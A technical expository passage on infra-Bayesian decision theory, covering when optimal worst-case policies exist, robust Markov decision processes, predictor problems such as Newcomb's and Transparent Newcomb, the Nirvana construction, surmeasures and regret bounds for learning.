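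Take a sequence of policies whose values approach v\*. There are only finitely many ways to act in the first round, so infinitely many policies in the sequence share one of them. Among those, infinitely many also share a plan for the second round, and so on. Let π\* be the policy made up of the shared plans. For every T, some policies arbitrarily late in the sequence agree with π\* for the first T rounds, so V(π\*) is at least v\* − γ^T. Since γ^T goes to 0 as T grows, V(π\*) = v\*.

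The argument only takes an infimum over the set of environments, so the set need not be closed or convex. For example, if the set contains all coins whose fixed chance of heads p is strictly below 1/4, "always call tails" is optimal even though no coin in the set yields its worst-case value of 3/4. This is because no policy can expect more than 1 − p from a coin, and p can be arbitrarily close to 1/4. The argument also covers a prior over several causal laws, because if each value changes by at most γ^T, so does their weighted average.

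The bound also gives how far ahead an agent must plan. If it picks the policy with the best worst case over the first T rounds and acts arbitrarily afterwards, it loses at most γ^T compared with the optimal policy. By this bound, an error of at most 0.01 requires planning 459 rounds ahead at γ = 0.99 and 44 rounds ahead at γ = 0.9. Even the 44-round search is hard, because with two actions and two observations there are 2^(2^44 − 1) policies, a number with about 5.3 trillion digits.

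### Utilities that reward waiting

Suppose the agent has a button. Pressing it for the first time at time t = 0, 1, 2, … gives utility 1 − 1/(t + 1), and never pressing it gives utility 0. Pressing one step later always gives more utility, so no time is best and no policy attains v\* = 1. The utility is discontinuous only at the history without a press. Histories with later and later presses converge to that history and their utilities approach 1, but its own utility is 0.

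Near-optimal policies are easy to find, since pressing at t = 99 gives a payoff of 0.99. But an agent that waits whenever pressing one step later would give a higher payoff never presses, and so gets the lowest payoff. To do well, it has to pick a particular time and press then, even though pressing later would give more.

Discounting removes the problem. If pressing at time t gives a reward of 1 − 1/(t + 1) in every round from then on, the normalised discounted sum is γ^t(1 − 1/(t + 1)).

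| First press at t = | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment without discounting | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Utility at γ = 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.547 | 0.525 | 0.349 | 0 |

At γ = 0.9 the best time to press is t = 3, which is worth 0.547. At γ = 0.99, t = 9 and t = 10 tie for best, each worth 0.822.

An optimal policy can exist without discounting or a continuous utility. Suppose the utility is 1 if a certain disaster never happens and 0 otherwise. This utility is discontinuous, like the payoff for heads ever coming up, but an optimal policy exists under every causal law. We build π\* as before from a sequence of policies whose values approach v\*. In any environment and for any T, some policies arbitrarily late in the sequence have the same chance as π\* of avoiding the disaster for T rounds. That chance is at least the value of each of those policies,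 so it is at least v\*. Since this holds for every T, countable additivity implies that π\* avoids the disaster forever with a chance of at least v\* in every environment.

The property that matters is upper semicontinuity, which means that the utility of a history is never lower than the limit of the utilities of histories that converge to it. A goal that the agent must reach eventually, with no deadline, lacks this property. For example, if a button works only once, pressing it at time t turns on a light with probability 1 − 1/(t + 1), and the utility is 1 if the light ever comes on, then the agent again has no best time to press. So an agent that wants to keep something from ever happening has an optimal policy, but one that wants to make something happen eventually may not.

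### Infinitely many actions or observations

Suppose the agent chooses once among infinitely many actions, numbered from 0, and action n pays 1 − 1/(n + 1). There is no best action, although the game lasts one round and involves no uncertainty. Action 99 pays 0.99, which is within 0.01 of the upper bound of 1. The diagonal argument fails at its first step, because an infinite sequence of policies need not contain infinitely many with the same first action.

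An optimal policy can still exist when the set of actions is infinite, if that set is compact. One example is the set of numbers from 0 to 1, which arises when an agent randomises by choosing the bias of a random-number generator. The environment must also respond continuously to the action, which is automatic when there are finitely many actions. Without continuity, there may be no best action. Suppose a seller names a price between 0 and 1, and the buyer accepts any price strictly below 1. The seller earns more by raising the price towards 1 but earns nothing at exactly 1, so no price is best. If prices must be in whole hundredths, the best price is 0.99.

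Schervish and colleagues' theorem on finitely additive probabilities suggests another repair. A finitely additive probability that assigns each action probability 0 would give the list of actions an expected payoff of exactly 1. But over any finite number of rounds, an agent that drew its pressing time from such a distribution would, with probability 1, behave exactly like an agent that never presses the button.

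An optimal policy still exists if the agent has finitely many actions but can observe any natural number in each round. There are only countably many finite histories, so a diagonal argument gives a subsequence of the policies π_n that converges to a limit policy π\*. In any one environment, finitely many observation strings of length T carry almost all the probability, and policies far enough along the subsequence agree with π\* on all of them. Their expected utilities in that environment therefore converge to that of π\*. Each of those utilities is at least the corresponding V(π_n), so π\* earns at least v\* in every environment.

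An optimal policy exists, but causal laws are no longer continuous. For example, an agent sees a number n, about which it knows nothing beforehand, and says yes or no, earning 1 for yes. The policy "say yes up to k" has worst-case value 0 for every k, because n may be larger than k. As k grows, these policies converge to "always say yes", which has value 1. An upward jump like this at a limit does not prevent an optimal policy from existing.

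Sensor readings that can be any real number are a harder case, because there are then uncountably many finite histories. Suppose the sensor shows a number x drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and the agent then calls heads or tails. When x falls in a certain interval, one call always earns 1 and the other always earns 0, but the agent knows neither the interval nor which call wins. Outside the interval, either call earns 1 with probability 1/2. A policy that called heads on exactly half of every interval would have an expected reward of 1/2 in every environment, and any imbalance lowers the worst case. By Lebesgue's density theorem, no measurable set fills exactly half of every interval, so no deterministic policy has a worst case of 1/2. Calling heads and tails on alternating stripes comes close, with a worst case of 0.495 for stripes of width 0.01. An agent that could trust a fair coin would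 get exactly 1/2 by calling whatever the coin showed.

### A condition on payoffs alone

Decision theorists have stated conditions for an optimal decision to exist that don't mention policies or histories. In *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, Troffaes (2018) considers a set of decisions, each with a gain that depends on an unknown state. Beliefs are represented by a closed convex set of finitely additive probabilities, and the states have no topology. An optimal decision exists if the set of gain functions is nonempty and compact in the supremum norm, where the distance between two gain functions is their largest difference in any state. This condition suffices for the worst-case rule and all the other rules he compares, including the one that maximises the best case.

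A causal law fits this framework if we treat the environment as the unknown state. The gain of a policy is then its expected utility as a function of the environment. Troffaes assumes that the state does not depend on the decision, which holds here because the set of environments is the same for every policy. By the γ^T bound, policies that agree for T rounds have gain functions at most γ^T apart in the supremum norm, so the gain functions form a compact set when there are finitely many actions and observations. The existence theorem for causal laws is therefore a special case of a result that has no conditions on the environments.

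The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the game with the unknown number, the gain functions of the policies "say yes up to k" are all at distance 1 from one another, so the set of gain functions is not compact, but "always say yes" is optimal.

Compactness also helps with ties, which are common under the worst-case rule. If pulling a lever gives a reward of 1 in some environments and 0 in the others, then pulling it and leaving it alone both have worst-case value 0. Both are therefore optimal, although pulling it is never worse and sometimes better. Troffaes discards such dominated decisions before applying any rule. He proves that if the gain functions are compact in the topology of pointwise convergence, which is a weaker requirement, then for every decision there is an undominated one that does at least as well in every state. Applying this result to an optimal policy gives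 one that is both optimal and undominated.

Whether a decision is optimal depends on which others are available. In Troffaes's numerical example, a coin has a chance of heads between 28% and 70%, and the option with the best worst case of the six pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands. An agent that could randomise would do better by choosing, with probability 1/5, an option that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and otherwise one that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. This mixture has an expected payoff of 2.4 on either face. An infra-Bayesian agent's policies are deterministic, so it can only get the mixture by using a random generator in the world, and the mixture is worth 2.4 to it only if it believes that the generator is fair and independent of the coin.

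### Which distance makes causal laws continuous

The topological proof, unlike the proof that counts rounds, depends on the choice of distance between distributions. For example, the policy that calls tails until round n and heads from then on converges to the policy "always call tails" as n grows. But histories include the agent's calls, so the two policies never produce the same history, and their distributions are at total variation distance 1 in every environment. The credal sets also stay at distance 1, so this causal law is not continuous under total variation, even if it contains a single environment. Under the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, the distributions are at most γ^n apart, which for γ = 0.9 is less than 0.01 from n = 44 onwards.

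Gelb's sequence uses both distances. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses total variation over a finite set of actions, where it is equivalent to the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric. The main text of the third part also uses total variation to define the distance between credal sets over infinite histories, where the two are no longer equivalent, but the accompanying proofs use the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric. The proposition "every causal law is continuous" is false under the main text's definition, though its proof is sound for the metric it uses.

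The proposition itself is false under total variation. Expected values of all bounded payoffs, including discontinuous ones, vary continuously in total variation. If causal laws were continuous in that sense, every bounded utility would have an optimal policy, but the undiscounted button has none. One could instead use a finer topology on the policies, in which a policy that deviates in round n is not close to one that never deviates. The policy space would then not be compact, because the policies that deviate in rounds 1, 2, 3 and so on would have no convergent subsequence.

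### Finding the policy

None of these proofs gives a practical way to find an optimal policy, but the fourth part of Gelb's sequence, *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes*, gives one for one class of causal laws. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the probabilities of the next state are known and depend only on the current state and the agent's action. A *supra-MDP* replaces those probabilities with a credal set for each state and action.

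Gelb's example is a tiger population that is either extant or extinct. Each year a conservation group either manages the population or does nothing. The population dies out with probability 0.06 if the group manages it, and with a probability somewhere between 0.08 and 0.2 if the group does nothing. Extinction is permanent. We can turn this into a two-year decision problem by valuing a living population at 0.9 a year and the money saved by doing nothing at 0.1 a year.

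The method works backwards from the last year, when doing nothing is best in either state and gives 1 if the tigers are extant and 0.1 if they are extinct. In the first year, managing gives 0.9 immediately and an expected 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.946 in the second year, a total of 1.846. Doing nothing gives 1 immediately and, in the worst case, where the extinction probability is 0.2, an expected 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82 in the second year, a total of 1.82. So the group should manage in the first year and do nothing in the second. If it had used the midpoint of the range, 0.14, doing nothing in the first year would have totalled 1.874 and looked better.

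*Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* prints a recursion that omits the loss incurred in every step before the last. This does not change the choice in the tiger example. But if the saving is worth 0.2 and a living population 0.8, the full calculation favours doing nothing in the first year (1.84, against 1.752 for managing), while the printed recursion still chooses managing because it counts only the final year. Adding each step's own loss inside the minimisation corrects the recursion.

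Each step requires finding the worst distribution in a credal set. If the set has finitely many corners, the worst distribution is at one of them, so for the tigers only 0.08 and 0.2 need checking. A 44-year plan requires this search once for each state and action in every year but the last, or 172 times in all.

Working backwards is valid because the choice of distribution in one year places no restriction on the choice in the next. Operations researchers, who call these models robust Markov decision processes, use the term "rectangular" for this property, as economists do for events. Suppose instead that a coin has one fixed chance p of heads, known only to lie between 1/4 and 3/4, and that the agent calls two tosses, earning 1 for each correct call. Calling heads and then tails earns an expected p + (1 − p) = 1 for every p, and no policy has a better worst case. A backward calculation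 assumes that the chance of heads can change between tosses, so it values each call at 1/4, for a total of 1/2. The existence theorem applies to both versions of the coin, but the recursion gives the correct value only for the version whose chance of heads can change.

*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that this limit is general. Models are compatible with dynamic programming only if the choices for different states are independent, though the choices for different actions in the same state may be linked. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field, therefore covers the existence of optimal solutions for general sets before specialising to rectangular ones.

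Over an infinite horizon with discounting, a supra-MDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Appel and Kosoy's proof starts from an optimal policy, which exists by the theorem above. Switching at any point to the policy that is optimal from the current state onwards never lowers the worst-case value. Repeating the switch round after round gives, in the limit, a policy that depends only on the current state. In the tiger example, there are four such policies to compare. At γ = 0.9, managing for as long as the tigers survive and doing nothing afterwards has a normalised worst-case utility of 0.62, against 0.42 for always doing nothing. The other two policies pay for management after extinction, and each does worse than the policy that takes the same action before extinction but does nothing afterwards.

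Most causal laws do not come from a supra-MDP, but *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* shows that each of them corresponds to a process whose state the agent cannot see. Each state consists of an environment and the whole history so far. An optimal policy exists, but the recursion gives no way to compute it because the process has infinitely many states, even when the original law has only two environments.

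## Worlds that react to the agent's policy

A causal law gives every policy the same set of environments, and each environment responds only to what the agent has done so far. A predictor also responds to what the agent would do. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor Omega puts $100 in an opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box ("one-boxing"), and leaves it empty if it expects the agent to also take a second box ("two-boxing"). The second box always holds $1. If Omega is never wrong, one-boxers get $100 and two-boxers get $1.

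A belief function describes such a world directly, by assigning each policy its own set of a-measures over the histories that policy can produce. In Newcomb's problem, the set for one-boxing contains only an a-measure that gives $100 with certainty, and the set for two-boxing contains only one that gives $1 with certainty. No single environment produces both results, because an environment that filled the box before the agent acted would give a two-boxer $101.

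The value V(π) of a policy is now the worst-case expectation over its own set. The founding posts normalise by applying the same shift and scale to every set, since normalising each policy's set separately could change which policy is best. If play never ends, the definition so far allows two policies that first differ in round one million to have unrelated sets.

### The condition on distant changes

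The founding posts require belief functions to be *Hausdorff-continuous*. If policies π_n agree with π for longer and longer, the sets the belief function assigns to them must approach the set it assigns to π in the Hausdorff distance.

If this test compared the full sets, even a well-behaved world would fail it, because upper completion puts pairs with arbitrarily large mass into every set. Suppose that two policies first differ in round T. A pair with mass k on a history that only the first policy can produce may be k·γ^T away from the nearest pair in the other policy's set. Since k has no limit, the distance between the sets is infinite for every T. The condition therefore compares only pairs whose λ + b is below a fixed bound. This bound is high enough to keep every minimal point, so the excluded pairs don't affect any value.

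Diffractor illustrates the condition with a repeated Newcomb's problem. The condition holds if Omega fills the box only when it expects the agent to one-box for the next 100 rounds, because a change of policy in round 1,000,000 then affects no box before round 999,900. Policies that agree for T rounds have values that differ by at most γ^(T−100), which at γ = 0.99 is about 2.7 times the bound for a causal law. The condition can hold even if Omega inspects the whole policy, as long as the distant parts of the policy have little influence on the present.

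The condition fails if Omega fills the box only when it expects the agent to one-box in that round and every later one. Two-boxing once in round 1,000,000 empties every box from round 0 through that round, and postponing it to round 1,000,000,000 does not reduce the effect on the early rounds.

### Existence needs less

One purpose of Hausdorff continuity is to guarantee that an optimal policy exists, but one exists even for the predictor it forbids. Suppose the first box gives a reward of 0.9 when full and the second box gives 0.1. An agent that always one-boxes gets 0.9 in every round. An agent that ever two-boxes finds the first box empty in every round up to and including the last one in which it two-boxes, or in every round if it two-boxes infinitely often. It gets at most 0.1 in each of those rounds, so always one-boxing is optimal.

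The value jumps at this policy. One-boxing until round n and two-boxing from then on is worth 0.1·γ^n, which tends to 0 as n grows, while the policies converge to one worth 0.9. As with causal laws, upward jumps don't prevent an optimal policy from existing, because existence needs only that V is upper semicontinuous, meaning that the value of a limit policy is never below the limit of the values.

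Hausdorff continuity guarantees this for every continuous payoff. If π_n is close to π, every a-measure in the set of π has a close neighbour in the set of π_n, so the worst-case value of π_n can be at most slightly higher than that of π. Hausdorff closeness also requires every a-measure in the set of π_n to have a close neighbour in the set of π, but that condition only rules out upward jumps in the worst-case value at π.

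Without the condition, whether an optimal policy exists depends on the reward function. Suppose an agent facing the forbidden predictor gets a reward of 1 for one-boxing on an empty box and 0 for anything else. A policy that two-boxes only in round n has value 1 − γ^n, which approaches 1 as n grows. A policy that never two-boxes has value 0, because every box is then full. No policy reaches 1, so none is optimal.

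A simpler example doesn't require the agent to have unusual preferences. Omega makes a single payment, in round 0, of 1 − 1/(t + 1), where t is the first round in which the agent will two-box. If the agent will never two-box, Omega pays nothing. In a game of T rounds, numbered from 0, the best plan is to two-box for the first time in the last round, which earns 1 − 1/T.

| Rounds in the game | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1000 | endless |
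|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best first round of two-boxing | 1 | 9 | 99 | 999 | none |
| Value of the best plan | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | no best plan |

As the game gets longer, the best plans converge to "never two-box", which is worth 0 in the endless game. As with the button that rewards waiting, an agent could get nearly 1 by committing to two-box in a late round. Discounting fixed the problem for the button, but it can't help here because the agent receives the whole reward in round 0.

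In a later revision of the theory, Appel replaced Hausdorff continuity with lower semicontinuity, which requires that, for every continuous payoff, the value of a limit policy is at most the limit of the values of the policies converging to it. This is the right condition for minimising over policies, which the revision does when it merges the beliefs about all policies into one set. Maximising over policies calls for upper semicontinuity instead.

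The revised definition is simpler, but it no longer guarantees a best policy, as a variant of the payment in round 0 shows. Omega now gives the agent a ticket that wins 1 with probability 1 − 1/(t + 1), where t is the first round of two-boxing in the play that follows a win. If there is no such round, the agent knows nothing about the ticket, so the agent's set contains every probability of winning. For any continuous payoff, the value of the limit policy is the lower of the values of winning and losing, while the values of the policies approaching it tend to the value of winning. The value can only drop at the limit, so the revised condition holds, but no policy attains the upper bound of 1.

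### What finite stages determine

Planning a finite number of rounds ahead is sound only if an infinite-horizon hypothesis is fully determined by its finite stages. The founding posts prove a theorem to this effect. A *policy stub* is a plan that stops specifying actions after some finite time. A belief function also assigns each stub a set of a-measures over the finite histories at which the stub stops. Truncating an a-measure for a full policy, which means discarding everything that happens after the stub stops, gives an a-measure for the stub with the same constant b.

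By the theorem, if a belief function meets the founding posts' conditions, its sets for stubs determine its sets for full policies, and vice versa. The set for a stub is the closed convex hull of the truncated a-measures from the sets of all full policies that extend the stub. The set for a full policy contains every a-measure whose truncations all lie in the sets of the policy's stubs.

Closure is necessary because finite stages cannot rule out a limit. For example, when the earlier set of all distributions over histories with exactly one head is truncated to any number of rounds, it contains the distribution in which every toss so far has been tails. Rebuilding the set from its truncations therefore adds the distribution in which every toss is tails forever. An agent's belief that heads will come up eventually cannot be expressed exactly through finite stages, though the difference affects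 only discontinuous payoffs.

Discontinuity in the policy does more harm, as the forbidden predictor shows. If the agent always one-boxes, every box is full. But the stub "one-box for n rounds" also has extensions that two-box later, and under those the first n boxes are empty. The stub's set therefore contains both outcomes, whatever n is. Rebuilding the set for "always one-box" from these stubs adds the history in which every box is empty, and the policy's value falls from 0.9 to 0. Every other policy that eventually settles on one-boxing loses value in the same way. The best policy in the rebuilt hypothesis is to two-box in every round, which is worth 0.1, instead of one-boxing as in the original.

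Hausdorff continuity prevents this, because late deviations then have little effect on early rounds, and all extensions of a long stub give approximately the same results for the rounds before it ends. Appel was surprised that the proof needed this condition. The proof also has to exclude from the sets for stubs any outcomes that no full policy could continue, since those would be lost in going to the infinite level and back.

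The space of policies is compact, so a continuous belief function is uniformly continuous, and for any tolerance a single planning horizon works for all policies. With the predictor that checks the next 100 rounds and γ = 0.99, an agent that plans 559 rounds ahead loses at most 0.01, while a causal law requires only 459 rounds for the same bound. With the forbidden predictor, a stub that has only one-boxed so far never determines even whether the first box is full, however long the stub is. An agent that finds the best 559-round plan and then acts arbitrarily may lose almost everything, although an optimal policy exists. Continuity therefore matters more for finite planning than for the existence of an optimal policy.

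### Updateless choice over a set of predictors

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, judged before any observation, and then follows it. The agent therefore considers how its policy affects what predictors do, even in situations it never faces. Infra-Bayesian updating is dynamically consistent, so it preserves this choice as observations come in.

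The founding posts connect the two theories through *policy-selection environments*, which give the probability of each observation from the history, the latest action and the policy itself. Each one must depend continuously on the policy. Given a set S of them, the agent assigns to each policy π the distributions over histories that π produces in the members of S. Theorem 6 of the founding posts on decision theory then establishes that

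argmax over π of inf over e in S of E(U) = argmax over π of the worst-case expectation of U under the resulting belief function,

where E(U) is the expected utility of π in the environment e. If S has one member, this is ordinary UDT. If S has several, it is a maximin version of UDT.

The theorem assumes that S has a *uniform modulus of continuity*. This means that for every δ > 0 there is an n such that any two policies that agree for the first n rounds produce distributions within δ of each other in every environment in S. A finite set meets this requirement because the largest n needed for any one member works for all of them.

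An infinite set of worlds can fail this condition even when each world is continuous in the policy. Let e_k be the world in which Omega checks that the agent one-boxes in the current round and the next k − 1, and let S contain every e_k. Each e_k is continuous, but the number of rounds on which two policies must agree to get similar results grows with k. A longer check can only leave more boxes empty, so a policy's worst case over S is the limit of its value as k grows, which equals its value against the forbidden predictor.

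The equation in the theorem holds without the uniform modulus, because the set for each policy has the same worst case as S, up to a shift and scale that are the same for all policies. The existence of a best policy does not depend on the uniform modulus either. An infimum of continuous functions is always upper semicontinuous, so any set of continuous policy-selection environments has a best policy for every continuous utility. In the example, the best policy is always one-boxing. The uniform modulus ensures that the belief function is Hausdorff-continuous, and therefore that finite planning works.

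In the founding posts, most of the other conditions on a hypothesis can be met by taking closures, convex hulls and upper completions. Starting from an arbitrary collection of sets without Nirvana, one for each policy, it is enough to check that the sets are nonempty, that their minimal points are bounded, that the assignment of sets to policies is Hausdorff-continuous, and that the payoffs can affect the worst case, so that normalisation is possible.

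### Nirvana

Learning theory and planning algorithms deal with ordinary environments, so it would be useful to turn a world that reacts to policies into a set of such environments. The founding posts do this by hard-coding predictions. Each possible policy gets one environment, in which the predictor acts as if the agent had that policy. If the agent ever acts differently, the history ends in *Nirvana*, a special observation that counts as infinite reward. The worst case is therefore never an environment in which the agent has a chance of contradicting the prediction.

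In Newcomb's problem there are two such environments.

| Hard-coded prediction | Agent one-boxes | Agent two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| one-box | $100 | Nirvana |
| two-box | Nirvana | $1 |
| worst case | $100 | $1 |

The worst cases are the payoffs against a perfect predictor, and each row is an environment that responds only to the agent's action.

The method fails when a false prediction keeps the agent out of the situation where it could be disproved. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a stranded person only if he predicts that she will pay him once they reach town. If he wrongly predicts that she won't, she never reaches town and can't prove him wrong. A blackmail victim, by contrast, can disprove the prediction. If the blackmailer writes only to people he expects to pay, a wrong prediction leads him to send the letter, and the victim proves him wrong by refusing to pay. With perfect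 predictors, the method fails only when the agent must accept a loss in a good situation to make that situation possible.

The founding posts call the belief functions that the translation preserves *pseudocausal*. In these functions, if an a-measure is in one policy's set and another policy could have produced every history to which the a-measure gives positive mass, then the a-measure must be in the second policy's set too. What happens to an agent therefore cannot depend on what it would do in situations that have probability zero. Adding Nirvana to a pseudocausal hypothesis gives a causal one, and deleting every a-measure that allows Nirvana gives back the original, so no value changes. Newcomb's problem is pseudocausal. So is counterfactual mugging, in which Omega tosses a coin, asks for money on tails, and on heads pays a larger sum only to agents who would have paid. It qualifies because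 the coin lands tails half the time, and the agent's choice then shows whether the prediction was right.

### Transparent Newcomb and the missing limit

In Transparent Newcomb, the agent can see whether the $100 box is full before it chooses. Omega fills the box if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full, but with probability ε it does the opposite of what it intended. The second box still holds $1. One policy, called *conditional*, is to one-box if the box is full and two-box if it is empty. Another is to always two-box.

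Suppose the agent follows the conditional policy and the hard-coded prediction is "always two-box". With probability 1 − ε the box is empty, and the agent takes $1, as predicted. With probability ε the box is full, the agent one-boxes, and the contradiction leads to Nirvana, so the expected reward is infinite for every ε above 0. The worst case for the conditional policy is therefore a correct prediction, which is worth 100(1 − ε) + ε dollars. Always two-boxing is worth (1 − ε) + 101ε dollars.

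| ε | Conditional policy, predicted correctly | Conditional policy, predicted always to two-box | Worst case for the conditional policy | Worst case for always two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $99.01 | infinite | $99.01 | $2.00 |
| 0.001 | $99.90 | infinite | $99.90 | $1.10 |
| 0 | $100 | $1 | $1 | $1 |

Now suppose the agent knows only that ε lies in (0, 0.01], so Omega sometimes errs but the agent doesn't know how often. The conditional policy is the unique best policy, with a worst case of $99.01, compared with $99 for always one-boxing and $1 for always two-boxing. Closing the set adds the case ε = 0, which lowers the conditional policy's worst case to $1, the same as always two-boxing. The agent then has no reason to one-box on a full box, and if it breaks the tie in favor of always two-boxing, an Omega that predicts correctly will almost always leave it with $1.

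This happens in a one-round game, where closing a set did not change the value of the earlier bets because their payoffs were real numbers. Nirvana's payoff is infinite, so its contribution to the expectation, ε times infinity, is infinite for every positive ε and 0 at ε = 0. Closing a set can therefore change the value of a bet in this setting.

The order of operations also matters. If the agent deletes the a-measures that allow Nirvana before closing each policy's set, the limit for the conditional policy is a full box and $100, and the recommendation stays the same. But the resulting belief function is not pseudocausal. The set for always two-boxing includes an empty box and $1, but the conditional policy's set does not, even though that policy could have produced the same outcome.

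### Surmeasures

The agent has some chance of Nirvana for every ε > 0, but the limit ε = 0 loses this information. A *surmeasure* keeps it by combining a measure with a label, "possible" or "impossible", for each history that ends in Nirvana. A history with positive mass must be labelled "possible", while one with zero mass may have either label. In the founding posts, the probability of a zero-mass history labelled "possible" is treated as an infinitesimal 0⁺, which still makes the expected reward infinite.

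The matching distance between two surmeasures is either the ordinary distance between the measures and their constants or γ^t, whichever is larger. Here t is the length of the shortest Nirvana history that is possible under one surmeasure and impossible under the other. In Transparent Newcomb, the contradiction is possible in all the environments with ε = 0.01, 0.001 and so on, so they stay at least a fixed distance from an environment where it is impossible. They converge to an environment with an empty box, $1, and a 0⁺ chance of a full box. Like the others, this environment is not the worst case, and the conditional policy keeps its value of $99.01.

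The founding posts prove that adding the missing limits under this distance to the ordinary measures gives exactly the surmeasures. This also restores compactness. If λ and b are bounded, every sequence of surmeasures has a convergent subsequence, because the measures have one and each of the countably many labels takes only two values. With surmeasures, every belief function that meets the founding conditions corresponds to a set of environments, including the belief functions for perfect Transparent Newcomb and Parfit's hitchhiker. One can also work directly with the belief function, which gives the right answer in both problems without Nirvana.

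Even with surmeasures, taking limits can lower a policy's value. Suppose the forbidden predictor has a hard-coded prediction that the agent will one-box until round n and then two-box. All the boxes up to round n are empty, and an agent that always one-boxes contradicts the prediction in round n and reaches Nirvana. As n grows, the contradiction happens later and its label contributes less to the distance between worlds, so the limit is a world with empty boxes and no Nirvana. Closing the set lowers the value of always one-boxing from 0.9 to 0. The theorem that translates belief functions into sets of surmeasures avoids this case because it assumes Hausdorff continuity.

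### Nirvana as a finite reward

Giving Nirvana infinite reward complicates the theory. A signed measure with negative mass on Nirvana could have a value of minus infinity, so the founding posts exclude such measures and apply upper completion only to the part of each set without Nirvana. Mixing causal hypotheses into a prior also breaks one of the conditions, so the agent has to remove Nirvana before mixing and put it back afterwards. The founding posts describe a cleaner alternative, in which Nirvana gives the maximum reward of 1 in every round from then on.

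Under this rule, Nirvana in round n contributes at most γ^n to the discounted sum, so utility is continuous again and closing a set changes nothing. The drawback is that a false prediction can be worth making. If Nirvana is worth N dollars, a conditional agent whom Omega expects to two-box gets (1 − ε) + εN, which is less than the value of a correct prediction whenever ε is below 99/(N + 98). At ε = 0.01, N must be at least 9,802 to prevent this.

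Suppose that a reward of 1 corresponds to $101, the most that one round can pay, and that the agent gets no rewards after the game unless it reaches Nirvana. Nirvana is then worth 101/(1 − γ) dollars.

| γ | Value of Nirvana | False predictions lower the worst case when ε is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $1,010 | 0.089 |
| 0.99 | $10,100 | 0.0097 |
| 0.999 | $101,000 | 0.00098 |

A more patient agent can handle more accurate predictors, but no agent with γ below 1 can handle a perfect one. If the agent knows only that ε lies in (0, 0.01], the worst case for the conditional policy is $1. Closing the set by adding ε = 0 doesn't change this, so continuity is restored.

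Appel's later revision gives Nirvana a utility of 1, however late it occurs, and derives Nirvana from the update rule. The agent starts with a set of distributions over histories that places no constraint on its own policy. To evaluate a policy, it updates on the event that the history is one the policy could produce, with an off-event payoff of 1. Every history that contradicts the policy then has the highest possible value, just as Nirvana does.

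This utility is not continuous, because histories that contradict a policy later and later can converge to one that never contradicts it. It is lower semicontinuous, so worst-case expectations extend to it, but closing a set can still lower a value when play never ends. The earlier example of contradictions that occur later and later still applies, because each contradiction gives the full utility of 1.

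The revision also gives a condition under which the translation can let the predictor be wrong without changing any value. Suppose that Nirvana is worth 1, ordinary payoffs lie between 0 and x, and the beliefs about each policy form a credal set. For every distribution that a wrong prediction could produce, the agent's chance of contradicting the prediction must be at least x times the total variation distance from that distribution to the credal set for the agent's actual policy. In Transparent Newcomb with ε = 0.01, the chance of contradiction is 0.01 and the distance is 0.99, so x can be at most 1/99. The condition therefore requires Nirvana to be worth at least 99 times the largest ordinary payoff, or $9,999, slightly more than the $9,802 that the conditional policy requires by itself.

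| Treatment of Nirvana | Can closing a set change a value? | False predictions that can still lower the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite reward, ordinary measures | yes, even in one round | those that the agent has no chance of contradicting |
| Infinite reward, surmeasures | only in endless play | none, if the belief function is Hausdorff-continuous |
| Utility 1, however late | only in endless play | those that the agent is too unlikely to contradict |
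| Reward 1 in every later round | no | those that the agent is too unlikely to contradict, or can contradict only much later |

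## Learning a class of hypotheses

An agent that knows which hypothesis holds can plan against the worst case that hypothesis allows. The fifth claim concerns an agent that begins with many hypotheses and has to learn by acting.

### Regret and the guarantee

Let V(π) again be the worst-case expected utility of a policy π under a causal law, and let v\* be the least upper bound of V over all policies. The *regret* of π against the law is v\* − V(π), the worst-case expected utility the agent loses by not knowing the law. A class of laws is *learnable* if one can choose a policy for each discount factor γ so that the regret against every law in the class tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. Weaker discounting reduces the utility an agent can lose while learning, because the first k rounds contribute at most 1 − γ^k. A hundred rounds of pure exploration can lower utility by 0.63 at γ = 0.99, but by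 at most 0.01 at γ = 0.9999.

The conceptual case for infra-Bayesianism rests on what low regret implies about the real world. Suppose the true environment e is one of the environments that define the law. Then, for every policy π,

expected utility of π in e ≥ V(π) = v\* − regret of π.

The inequality holds because V(π) is an infimum over a set that contains e, and the equality is the definition of regret. The set need not be closed or convex, the payoff need not be continuous, and v\* need not be attained. If e belongs to several laws, the bound holds for each, so the agent gets the best of these bounds. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) makes the same point for repeated decisions.

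For example, suppose an agent predicts one bit per round and earns 1 for each correct prediction, under the earlier law that every other bit is 0, with the zeros in the even rounds. Predicting 0 in every even round earns (1 − γ)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 1/(1 + γ), which is 0.5025 at γ = 0.99. The odd rounds add no guaranteed reward, since for every deterministic policy some stream of bits makes all its odd predictions wrong. An agent with regret 0.01 against this law therefore earns at least 0.4925 in any world where the even bits are 0, even if no computer could simulate the process that generates the odd bits.

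The guarantee covers only what the law constrains. If the odd bits are in fact all 1, an agent that always predicts 0 has no regret against this law, yet it misses half the bits. To be sure of doing better, the agent needs another law in its class under which the odd bits are predictable. The task also doesn't distinguish the two theories, since a Bayesian whose hypotheses all treat the odd bits as fair coin tosses learns the even bits just as well, because the odd bits are equally likely under every hypothesis. The guarantee matters more where a wrong model of the unconstrained part leads to bad bets, as it did for Bob in the game against Omega.

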